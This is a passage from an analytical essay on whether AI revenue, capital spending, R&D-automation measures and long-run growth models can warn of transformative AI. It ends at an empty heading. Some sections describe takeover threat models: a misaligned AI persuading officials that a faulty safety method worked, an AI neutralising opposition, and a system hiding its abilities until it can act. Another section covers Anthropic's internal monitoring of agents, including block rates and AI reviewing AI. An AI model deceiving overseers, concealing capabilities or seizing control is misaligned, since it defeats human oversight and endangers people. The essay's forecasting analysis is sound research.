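### AI revenue and spending

Today, the obvious place to apply this is AI companies. Axios (2026) reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The newest figure for Anthropic, which Reuters (2026) attributed to a source, is a revenue run rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July. Together they come to about $135 billion a year. World output is above $110 trillion, so the two companies' sales equal roughly 0.12% of it, close to the starting share in the worked example.

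Their revenue is also growing faster than the new part does there. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion for 2025, according to its finance chief (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). A rise from $20 billion to $70 billion by late September implies a doubling about every five months. The exact pace is uncertain because a mid-August report put the figure at just over $40 billion (The Business Times, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Revenue may not have risen by 70% in under seven weeks, since the August and September figures may use different definitions or refer to different dates. Even the August figure implies a doubling every seven or eight months.

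Revenue differs from value added, which is what a company sells minus what it buys from other companies. National accounts add up value added to get output. Suppose a software firm charges a lawyer $100 for an AI assistant and pays $60 of that to OpenAI, which pays $40 to a cloud provider. The three companies together report $200 of revenue, but the lawyer has bought only $100 worth of service, and OpenAI's value added is $20. Even the $100 overstates the gain in output if the lawyer used to spend the same money on a paralegal who has not found other work. But revenue also leaves out free consumer services and the AI that companies such as Google build for their own use.

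A run rate exaggerates further, because it scales one recent month's or quarter's sales up to a full year. If a company's sales double every six months, its sales over the past 12 months are only about 54% of its current run rate.

These errors affect the level of the series more than its growth rate. If value added stays at a third of revenue, measuring the sector by revenue makes it look 1.6 doublings closer to any given share of output than it is, but doesn't change its doubling time. The growth rate becomes misleading only when the ratio changes, for instance because more firms start reselling the same models to each other.

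Like AI sales, the quantity of AI is growing fast. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* cites estimates that American AI computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by about 2,290% in 2024. These figures matter because a sector's contribution to total growth is its share of output times the growth in the quantity it produces, but revenue, unlike quantity, can show whether that share is rising. Buyers are spending several times as much on AI as they did a year ago even though a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, which is the opposite of what happens when *a* is below 0. However, some of that spending comes from firms buying AI for the first time, and this source of growth will run out.

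Capital spending is another indicator of the sector's growth. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to invest 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The $725 billion equals about 0.65% of world output, and the increase alone equals nearly 0.3%. Purchases of new equipment and buildings count as final spending, so they largely avoid the double counting in revenue, although not all of this investment is for AI. But unlike revenue, which measures what customers pay now, capital spending depends on what executives expect to earn later, and they can cut it if customers don't appear.

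If the two companies' sales were all value added and doubled every year, they would add a percentage point to total growth in about four years, when sales reached about $1.7 trillion, given the economy's current size. Four years is long enough to find out whether sales growth slows as the companies get larger. If sales doubled every six months instead, they would add a percentage point in about 16 months, and a forecaster would have only a few quarterly figures to judge from.

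## The case that economic output will move too late

A few quarters of warning help only if people can still change what happens next. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people may lose that ability before growth in world output rises. He thinks forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their power to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen without an obvious disaster, when a company deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier if weaker systems have already changed the course of events for the worse. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence gradually.

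### Two effects with separate delays

Kokotajlo treats faster output growth as an effect of AI capabilities. He considers other possible causes, such as fusion power and space mining, and doubts that any of them will matter within twenty years. The point of no return would be an effect of AI capabilities too, though perhaps of different ones, and each effect has its own delay. In years, the notice that output gives is therefore

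warning = (P + p) − (G + g).

G is the date when AI becomes able to speed up world growth, and g is the delay before growth rises. P is the date when AI becomes able to cause the point of no return, and p is the delay before it does.

Suppose AI that could speed up growth arrives in 2030 but takes five years to spread, while a dangerous capability arrives in 2033 and leads to a point of no return within a year. Growth then rises in 2035, at least a year after the point of no return, even though the useful capability came three years before the dangerous one.

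Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know which will come first. He argues that output is a reliable guide only if the two sets of capabilities arrive together and the two delays are similar. For illustration, suppose that forecasters expect two years of warning, and that each of the four quantities has an independent error with a standard deviation of two years. The length of the warning then has a standard deviation of four years, and the point of no return comes first about 31% of the time. If the same capabilities cause both effects, the errors in P and G cancel, but errors in the delays still put the point of no return first about 24% of the time. Output gives some notice in the other cases, so this is a reason to watch other indicators alongside it.

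He expects g to be long for several reasons. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms. AI systems would also have to cost less than the workers they replace, whereas a political faction could find a single system worth a million dollars a day. Power can change hands quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might only need to persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying anyway. Other routes need no misaligned AI. For example, rival governments could keep their best systems off the market, or AI persuasion could damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve safety problems.

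Christiano remained unconvinced when he and Kokotajlo discussed the essay. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies can deploy them before much better versions exist, which would shorten g. But factories were slow to reorganise around electric motors, which suggests the opposite, and economists who study such technologies argue that output may even fall at first.

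### Two scenarios in which output misleads

Kokotajlo describes one future in which people get plenty of warning but economic growth stays flat. Weaker AI systems are very profitable, everyone is alarmed, and developers have learned from small failures what can go wrong. But new technology takes years to spread, and the point of no return comes before growth rises. AI research then speeds up so much that world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without ever being near 30%. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's doubling test.

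In the other future, a government and a technology company take over the country's main computing centres and train a human-level AI. At $10,000 per hour of thought, the AI is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition. The point of no return passes quickly. Costs and legal restrictions then hold back growth, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. The test would classify this as a slow takeoff, although few people had any warning.

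Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. He lists smaller failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about risk, progress spread over many projects, and a world that is visibly changing fast. All are harder to measure than output, but he says he would rather define the right thing imprecisely than define the wrong thing precisely.

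He does accept that the market value of leading AI companies is a significantly better indicator than world output. Share prices can move on expectations before products spread, which removes much of g. His argument therefore counts mainly against totals such as world output, and much less against indicators from the AI sector.

Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some economic effect should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and by then it could probably make at least one route to the point of no return possible. This reply is fair for total growth but weaker for revenue, because AI companies can earn billions of dollars while automating far less than 30% of tasks.

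### European power before 1700

Kokotajlo offers the European conquests as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and coastal forts dominated the oceans. He thinks that by then non-Europeans could do little to prevent European dominance. Yet world output on Roodman's chart was still following roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and Kokotajlo sees world growth really picking up around 1850.

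One critic replied that growth had already changed by then, and offered estimates of annual population growth.

| Population | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better indicator than the world total, because growth should rise there first. But he pointed to bursts of world output growth before 1500, including one of 0.47% a year in the early fourteenth century. An observer could have dismissed the growth before 1700 as another burst, and he argued that the point of no return had passed by the time the figure for 1700 was available.

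The critic then argued that, at modern speeds, the equivalent would be an economy that doubles in 15 years and again in seven, with observers agreeing only at the end of the seven years that a new era had begun. That would not surprise someone who expects a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

His reading of 1700 is also debatable. Most people in Asia still lived in states that no European power controlled, above all the Qing and Mughal empires, and it is easier to call the outcome settled in hindsight. Still, the case shows that growth can accelerate in the countries that are gaining power without showing up in the world total.

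### Normal growth until a sudden end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a stronger claim. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. In his view, world output would never pass through an intermediate stage, and no other economic series would reliably show how close that moment was.

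Part of Yudkowsky's reasoning is that regulation would slow AI's economic effects. He argued that an AI able to design a vaccine in an hour would save almost no time, because people can already design one in a day and the remaining time goes to trials and approvals. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. Governments can delay the car, but a system powerful enough to take over would not need their permission. Such a system might also hide its abilities until it could act safely, which would keep its economic effects small until then.

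Yudkowsky also expects thresholds in the technology itself. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions and grows without limit if it causes 1.001, though the two reactors look almost identical. He thinks AI that improves AI could behave the same way.

Christiano expected weaker versions to come first, so he thought a system that needed a month to improve itself to overwhelming power would probably precede one that needed a day. He expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries and to attract trillions of dollars of investment. He thought regulation might block construction or medicine in some countries but was unlikely to stop factories, robots and solar panels everywhere. He also complained that Yudkowsky's view implies astonishing events at the end but almost nothing that could be checked before then.

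The $725 billion of capital spending that four technology companies plan for 2026 fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky doubted that AI could earn enough under existing regulation to attract trillions, although he didn't rule it out. Ordinary output growth in 2026 is weak evidence either way, since both expected it at this stage. Christiano thought growth of 10% in a single year would very likely come before any catastrophe, but admitted it might come too late to help.

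Christiano proposed tracking the speed of AI research instead. He expected AI to double that speed at some point, perhaps double it again six months later, and then again three months after that. When Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would measure, Christiano suggested the fall in computing power needed for a given task, or the improvement in results for a fixed budget. Several organisations have since tried to build such measures.

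### How much of the research AI does

The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* asks which measures would have shown computers replacing typists, since economic output did not. The number of typists, or of pages they typed, would have been an obvious choice. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a similar measure for AI research. It estimates how much of the company's research and development is carried out by its model, Claude.

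According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examines internal records, including Slack messages, and rates each kind of work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, AI takes no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, from identifying a problem to deploying the solution.

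Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such an index and risk using AI to evaluate AI's work.

The jump from 1% to 26% looks more abrupt than the underlying change may have been. If Claude was close to level 4 on many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have brought them all to that level at once. Extrapolation is also difficult, because another 26-fold rise would give 676%. On the logit scale that the Stanford lab uses for shares, repeating the step from 1% to 26% would give about 92% by February 2027. But this assumes that the remaining tasks are as easy to automate as the first ones, which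 they may not be.

OpenAI uses a pass-or-fail criterion. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defined an automated "research intern" as a system that does well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. It announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. Its next goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is an AI researcher by March 2028. Because a criterion like this gives only a date and not a growth rate, it can't show whether progress is speeding up between goals.

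*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures because benchmarks may not reflect real automation. One is capital's share of spending on AI research. If AI systems replace researchers, companies should spend relatively more on computers and less on salaries. Like capital's share of national income, this share could rise for other reasons, such as a decision to train larger models with the same staff.

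Hours of work are easier to count. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than people in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If that ratio includes waiting time, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per human hour. Code shows a similar gap between activity and results. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports about five times as many code changes per engineer as six months earlier, along with the study's caveat that more code is not necessarily better code.

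### From share of work to speed of progress

A company can automate much of its work and still advance at nearly the old speed if the remaining work takes most of the time. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Suppose they are right, but researchers spend half of each project waiting for experiments to run. Making the other half 12 times as fast cuts the project to 54% of its former length, so the company works only 1.85 times as fast.

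METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the speed of the whole company by comparing how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. It uses a version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many test scores. The Indian Express quotes METR's finding that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

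*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, perhaps because some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up, or because its rivals have sped up less. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the new rate look faster.

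Anthropic's own published estimates are lower than METR's and remain below a doubling. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an earlier estimate of at least 1.5 from the report for Claude Opus 5.5. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

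| Measure at Anthropic | Comparison | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Work that Claude leads, as a share of all AI research work | 26% (August) |
| Agent hours | Hours of interactive agents against hours of employees | 6 to 1 (August) |
| Code changes per engineer | Now against six months earlier | About 5 times |
| Staff estimates | Own productivity with AI against without it | About 12 times (October) |
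| Pace of benchmark progress | Since October 2025 against the period before | 1.9 times (October) |

Even the last row does not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that rise. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period.

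A different definition gives a higher figure. Suppose growing computing power and better methods each contributed 0.5 to earlier progress, for a total of 1. If total progress doubled to 2 while computing power still contributed 0.5, better methods must now contribute 1.5, three times as much as before.

These distinctions matter for comparisons with *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* tracks a research multiplier, which compares a company's progress in methods with the progress it would make without AI. Mowshowitz says METR's doubling puts Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. That claim depends on how one measure is converted into the other, and the two rough conversions above differ by a factor of almost two.

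### Whether the speed-up will continue

A single doubling is also consistent with very different futures. Suppose an initial improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce r times as much further improvement, and each later round is again r times the one before. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

When r is 0.5, feedback doubles the original improvement and then fades. When r is 0.9, feedback multiplies the improvement by ten, and when r is 1 or more, the improvement has no limit. Yudkowsky's reactor example works the same way. A forecaster who sees a doubling can't tell from the doubling alone whether the process is almost finished or has only begun. The forecaster can learn more by checking whether each later round of improvement is larger or smaller than the one before.

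Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in methods, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. But people at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant, and as of August no measured part of the research was fully autonomous.

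The speed of research is weak evidence of whether people can still control it, which was Kokotajlo's original concern. Anthropic has also published figures on control. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but people saw only about 50 of them, so much of the supervision already depends on other AI systems.

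### Laboratories that grade themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Those companies choose what to measure, collect the data and decide what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls their disclosures patchy and voluntary, and warns that they may be too limited to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

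Outside reviewers have faulted such evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. In its own assessment in November, METR described an acceleration of that kind.

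The November assessment is more independent than the company's index, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, but readers need to know the causes to predict whether the speed-up will last, and they have to trust METR's judgement on them.

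Anthropic also has incentives both to report fast progress and to play it down. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome fast progress. But crossing the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy could require the company to do more. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and once defined transformative AI by output growth, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stands under the policy.

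## Which past to compare with, from animal brains to industry

Measurements from inside AI companies cover a few years at most and include no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters have to look much further back to judge how large such changes might be, how suddenly they could arrive and how much time usually passes between them. In that longer record, Hanson sees a few eras of steady growth with jumps between them. Other researchers see a single curve that has bent upwards since the Stone Age, and some think the early figures are too poor to tell the two apart.

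### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson fitted two models to world output since two million BCE and added the growth of animal brains to each as an earlier mode. The last column gives how many times output doubled because of each mode in his preferred model.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simple sum | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years | About 16, of brain size |
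| Foragers' output | 224,000 years | 230,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farmers' output | 909 years | 860 years | 7.6 |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | None | 58 years | None |
| Industry's output | 6.3 years | 15 years | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

These figures come from the May 2000 version. In the latest version, from December 2000, Hanson keeps the three output modes and both models, and says in the abstract that each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. His forecast changed more. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 he expected it within a century and gave the doubling time in weeks, and in the December version he gave it in days. The change from weeks to days may be smaller than it sounds, because the shortest doubling time in the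 May version is 1.3 weeks, or about nine days.

The simple sum adds four exponential curves, each with its own starting level and growth rate. A slow curve that starts high dominates first, and a fast one that starts very low overtakes it later. The sum can't be literally true over the whole period, because each new mode has to begin at some point. Industry's curve becomes the largest in 1903, so if it had always doubled every 15 years, industrial output in the year 1 would have been worth far less than a trillionth of a cent.

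The preferred model joins three exponentials with the formula from Hanson's simulated transition, in which an exponent sets how gradually one mode replaces another. Both models have eight adjustable parameters, but the preferred one has a total squared error 8.5% smaller. It also omits the other model's mode that doubles every 58 years, which Hanson could not interpret and which seems to be there only to slow the transition.

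The two doubling times for industry, 6.3 and 15 years, describe the same recent data. In the preferred model, the change from farming to industry is so gradual that its midpoint falls in 2020, when growth is about 5.5% a year, halfway between farming's 0.08% and industry's 11%. By the formula, growth takes about 430 years (roughly 1800 to 2230) to go from a tenth of the way to nine-tenths. So in the preferred model growth keeps rising for another two centuries even if no new mode appears, while in the simple sum it levels off at 4.6%.

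### Two numbers for two million years

Most of Hanson's 54 data points began as population estimates. The economist Brad De Long had turned population into output by assuming a relation between population growth and income per person, and Hanson expressed the result as a number of people living at subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two others: about 10,000 people in two million BCE, based on genetic evidence, and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

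The estimate of the foragers' doubling time therefore rests on very little data. Growth from 10,000 people to half a million is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 220,000 years. Growth from there to the usual estimate of four million people in 10,000 BCE is three more doublings, one every 250,000 years. A steady exponential fits because these two rates are close.

Roodman doubts both of Hanson's replacements. The genetic evidence concerns the breeding population from which modern people descend, and more people may have been alive. The half-million figure looks like an arithmetic error. The 1984 article it comes from multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which makes 9.65 million. Roodman wrote to the article's author, Kenneth Weiss, who readily assumed there was an error. If 9.65 million people were alive in 750,000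 BCE, the population would have fallen by more than half before farming began, and the foragers would have no steady growth rate.

Roodman prefers the older figures that Hanson discarded, from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, but only because nobody has clearly improved on them. Deevey estimated that there were 125,000 people in one million BCE, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. On these figures, the population doubled every 233,000 years in the first interval, every 158,000 in the second, and every 58,000 as it grew to four million by 10,000 BCE. Growth would then have accelerated within the forager era, which fits a single rising curve. But both Deevey's figures and the ones Hanson used are guesses, and the choice between them determines whether growth over the first two million years looks constant or gradually accelerating.

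### What the brains add to the forecast

The estimate that the largest brain doubled in size every 34 million years combines two trends from the fossil record. The body mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body volume to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million. Together, these trends imply 1/50 + (2/3)/70, or 0.0295, doublings of the largest brain per million years, which is one every 34 million. This assumes that the same animals followed both trends, which the largest dinosaurs did not, because their brains were small.

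Brain size is also a different kind of quantity from output. The size of the largest brain describes one species at a time and doesn't depend on how many animals have it. Output adds up what everybody produces, and foragers raised it mainly by becoming more numerous. Hanson admits that brain growth isn't obviously growth in world product. In the abstract of his April 2000 draft, the claim that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the last holds only "if we count" the brains.

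Leaving out animal brains hardly changes the forecast of how fast the next growth mode would be. Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. In the preferred model, foragers' output doubled 152 times as fast as brain size, farmers' 246 times as fast as foragers', and industry's 144 times as fast as farmers'. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives next doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Without brains, only the first is lost, so the range is still 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Converting brain size to output would not matter much either. If output rose with the square of brain size, it would have doubled every 17 million years, giving a forecast of 4.3 weeks. If it rose with the square root, the forecast would be 1.1 weeks. Nobody knows the right power or has shown that there is one.

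The date of the next mode is more sensitive to which earlier modes are included. Hanson assumes that industry will last for as many doublings of output as some earlier mode did. Using the counts for farming and foraging, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the count of 16 for animal brains, it would arrive in 2072. A new mode therefore looks overdue unless the forecaster includes animal brains. Even the 2072 date assumes that growth keeps rising as the preferred model predicts. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, and at that pace the sixteenth doubling would come around 2130.

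Hanson also tried counting doublings of the growth mode's own curve instead of doublings of total output. This moves the dates to 2067 and 2075, or to 2120 if animal brains are included. Because there are so few earlier modes, the dates depend as much on the counting method as on the history.

The simple sum gives a much wider range of speeds. Its successive ratios are about 148, 267, 15 and 4, so its next doubling time could be anywhere from three weeks to four years. Most of the precision in the headline forecast comes from choosing the model without a 58-year mode.

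### Forecasting the twentieth century from 1900

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold rise and the preferred model a 22-fold rise. The actual rise in his series was 37-fold. The preferred model's shortfall looks smaller in yearly terms, with growth of 3.1% a year instead of 3.6%.

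The preferred model's main error was in the date: it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060, compared with 2020 when the full data were used. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 from the full data, even though by 1900 world output had never doubled in anything close to six years. Hanson concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates, which is a problem for anyone who mainly wants to know when to expect transformative AI.

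The test was easier than a real forecast would have been, because Hanson chose the form of the models knowing how the century had gone. The model he prefers did worse than the other. The 37-fold rise also appears to include an adjustment. According to Roodman, De Long added a quadrupling to growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods that ordinary statistics miss. Spread evenly, that is a doubling per century, so without it output would have risen about 18-fold. Roodman left the adjustment out of his own series because goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and he had no way to measure by how much.

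The years since publication are a fairer test. From 2000 to 2019, growth with a 15-year doubling time would have multiplied output by 2.4, and the preferred model implies a factor of about 2.7. Output actually grew by a factor of 2.0, or roughly 2.3 if De Long's allowance for quality continues at the same rate. Both models overestimated growth, and the preferred model was again further off.

### One accelerating curve

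In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, predicted that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". They probably chose a Friday the thirteenth as a joke, but they based the prediction on a serious model. People compete for resources, which slows growth, but they also copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up, so the growth rate can depend on how many people there are. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the model fitted 24 population estimates from the year 0 to 1958, and its best exponent, which is B in the growth equation, was about 1.

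The forecast was wrong, but this wasn't apparent from population size for years. Willms notes that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, there were more people than the formula predicted. Yet population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman writes in his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, and it has since halved. When B is 1, the formula's growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, so it passed 2.1% in 1979 and reached 3% by 1994. Someone who compared growth rates would have seen the break by 1979 at the latest, whereas population sizes alone still made the formula look sound in 1994.

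The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a basis in growth theory in 1993. His argument takes four steps.

1. Output equals A × P^α, where P is population, A is the level of technology, and α is below 1 because the amount of land doesn't grow.
2. Before modern times, any gain in income allowed more children to survive, until income per person was back at subsistence. A × P^(α − 1) therefore stayed constant, and population grew 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.
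3. Each person has the same small chance of finding an idea that everyone can use. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to P.
4. Population growth is therefore proportional to population, which means that B is 1.

If each discovery makes the next one harder, B drops below 1, but it can stay above zero. Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from a million years ago to 1960, just before growth peaked. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 in one regression and 1.03 in another.

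Other researchers have fitted similar curves to output. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, place the critical time at 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and output. The date depends heavily on which period the curve is fitted to. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth from the years 0 to 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the late twentieth century.

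### Roodman's version and its misses

Roodman added chance to the curve. In outline, his equation is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock,

where y is world output and δ covers steady losses, such as knowledge that people forget. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and each one feeds into later growth. A history in which somebody invents the wheel a thousand years earlier can reach takeoff much sooner. In 20 simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE and some have still not done so by 5000 CE.

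His preferred data start in 10,000 BCE, use one observation per decade after 1950, and give a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Adding Deevey's earlier data moves the median to 2041, or to 2060 if he also uses yearly figures after 1950. Errors in the ancient numbers have a fairly small effect. Lowering every observation by its estimated uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest, moves the median to 2050, and raising every observation by its uncertainty moves it to 2043. But the same model gives 2175 when it is fitted to population.

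Even with a fit this good, the model could get the pattern of growth wrong, so Roodman tested how well it would have predicted output from earlier data alone. He fitted it to data through 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. After he added the 1820 figure to the data, output in 1870 was again above the 90th percentile, and so was output in 1913. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among his 14 dates would be about 1%. By contrast, every observation since 1990 is low relative to the model's predictions, though Roodman's technical paper dates the run of low values from 1960.

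Several high values followed by several low ones are what a step would leave behind. Roodman takes the high ones as strong evidence that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past. The low ones bear more directly on the forecast. On a hyperbolic curve, the time left until infinity is

1 / (B × current growth rate).

With B at 0.55 and 28 years left until 2047, the curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.6% since 2000. The curve now implies nearly 9%. If a forecaster keeps B but starts from actual growth, the date moves from 2047 to about 2069, and it moves later with every year of ordinary growth.

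Roodman thinks a singularity in a model shows that the model has left out something that will start to matter, such as the limited energy the Earth receives from the sun. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that production depletes, output surged and then collapsed to zero.

### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that the data before 1500 can't support a curve of accelerating growth. As far as Garfinkel could trace them, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But a single transition from slow farming economies to fast industrial ones explains this at least as well as a trend already ten thousand years old.

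If the true population in the year 1 was 50% larger than the usual estimate, average growth from then until 1500 would be lower by 0.027 percentage points a year, and average growth over the previous 10,000 years would be higher by 0.004 points a year. Both rates are only a few hundredths of a percent to begin with, so this one correction could erase the acceleration between them. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman adopts an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for the year 1.

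Garfinkel also ran a regression on the population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values such as 0.4, which would mean accelerating growth. Kremer's value of 1 is well outside it. Taken at face value, these data are evidence against Kremer's value but don't show whether growth was accelerating.

Garfinkel turned to archaeology for better evidence. Archaeologists radiocarbon-date charcoal, bones and seeds, and the number of finds from each century roughly indicates how many people were alive. Many of these records show a burst of population growth within a particular region at some point between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. The studies often connect the burst to the start of intensive farming, though Garfinkel was unsure whether anyone had defined "intensive" independently of the population data.

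Some of the radiocarbon evidence also weakens Hanson's link between a way of life and a growth rate. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies living at the same time in North America. Hanson's farmers double about 250 times as fast as his foragers. The two findings can both be true, but only if the North American foragers were in an unusually fast period. They must have been, because foragers who doubled every 900 years would multiply about 2,000-fold in 10,000 years, and they can't have done that for most of their history. But then something other than farming was able to raise growth as much as farming did.

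### The replies

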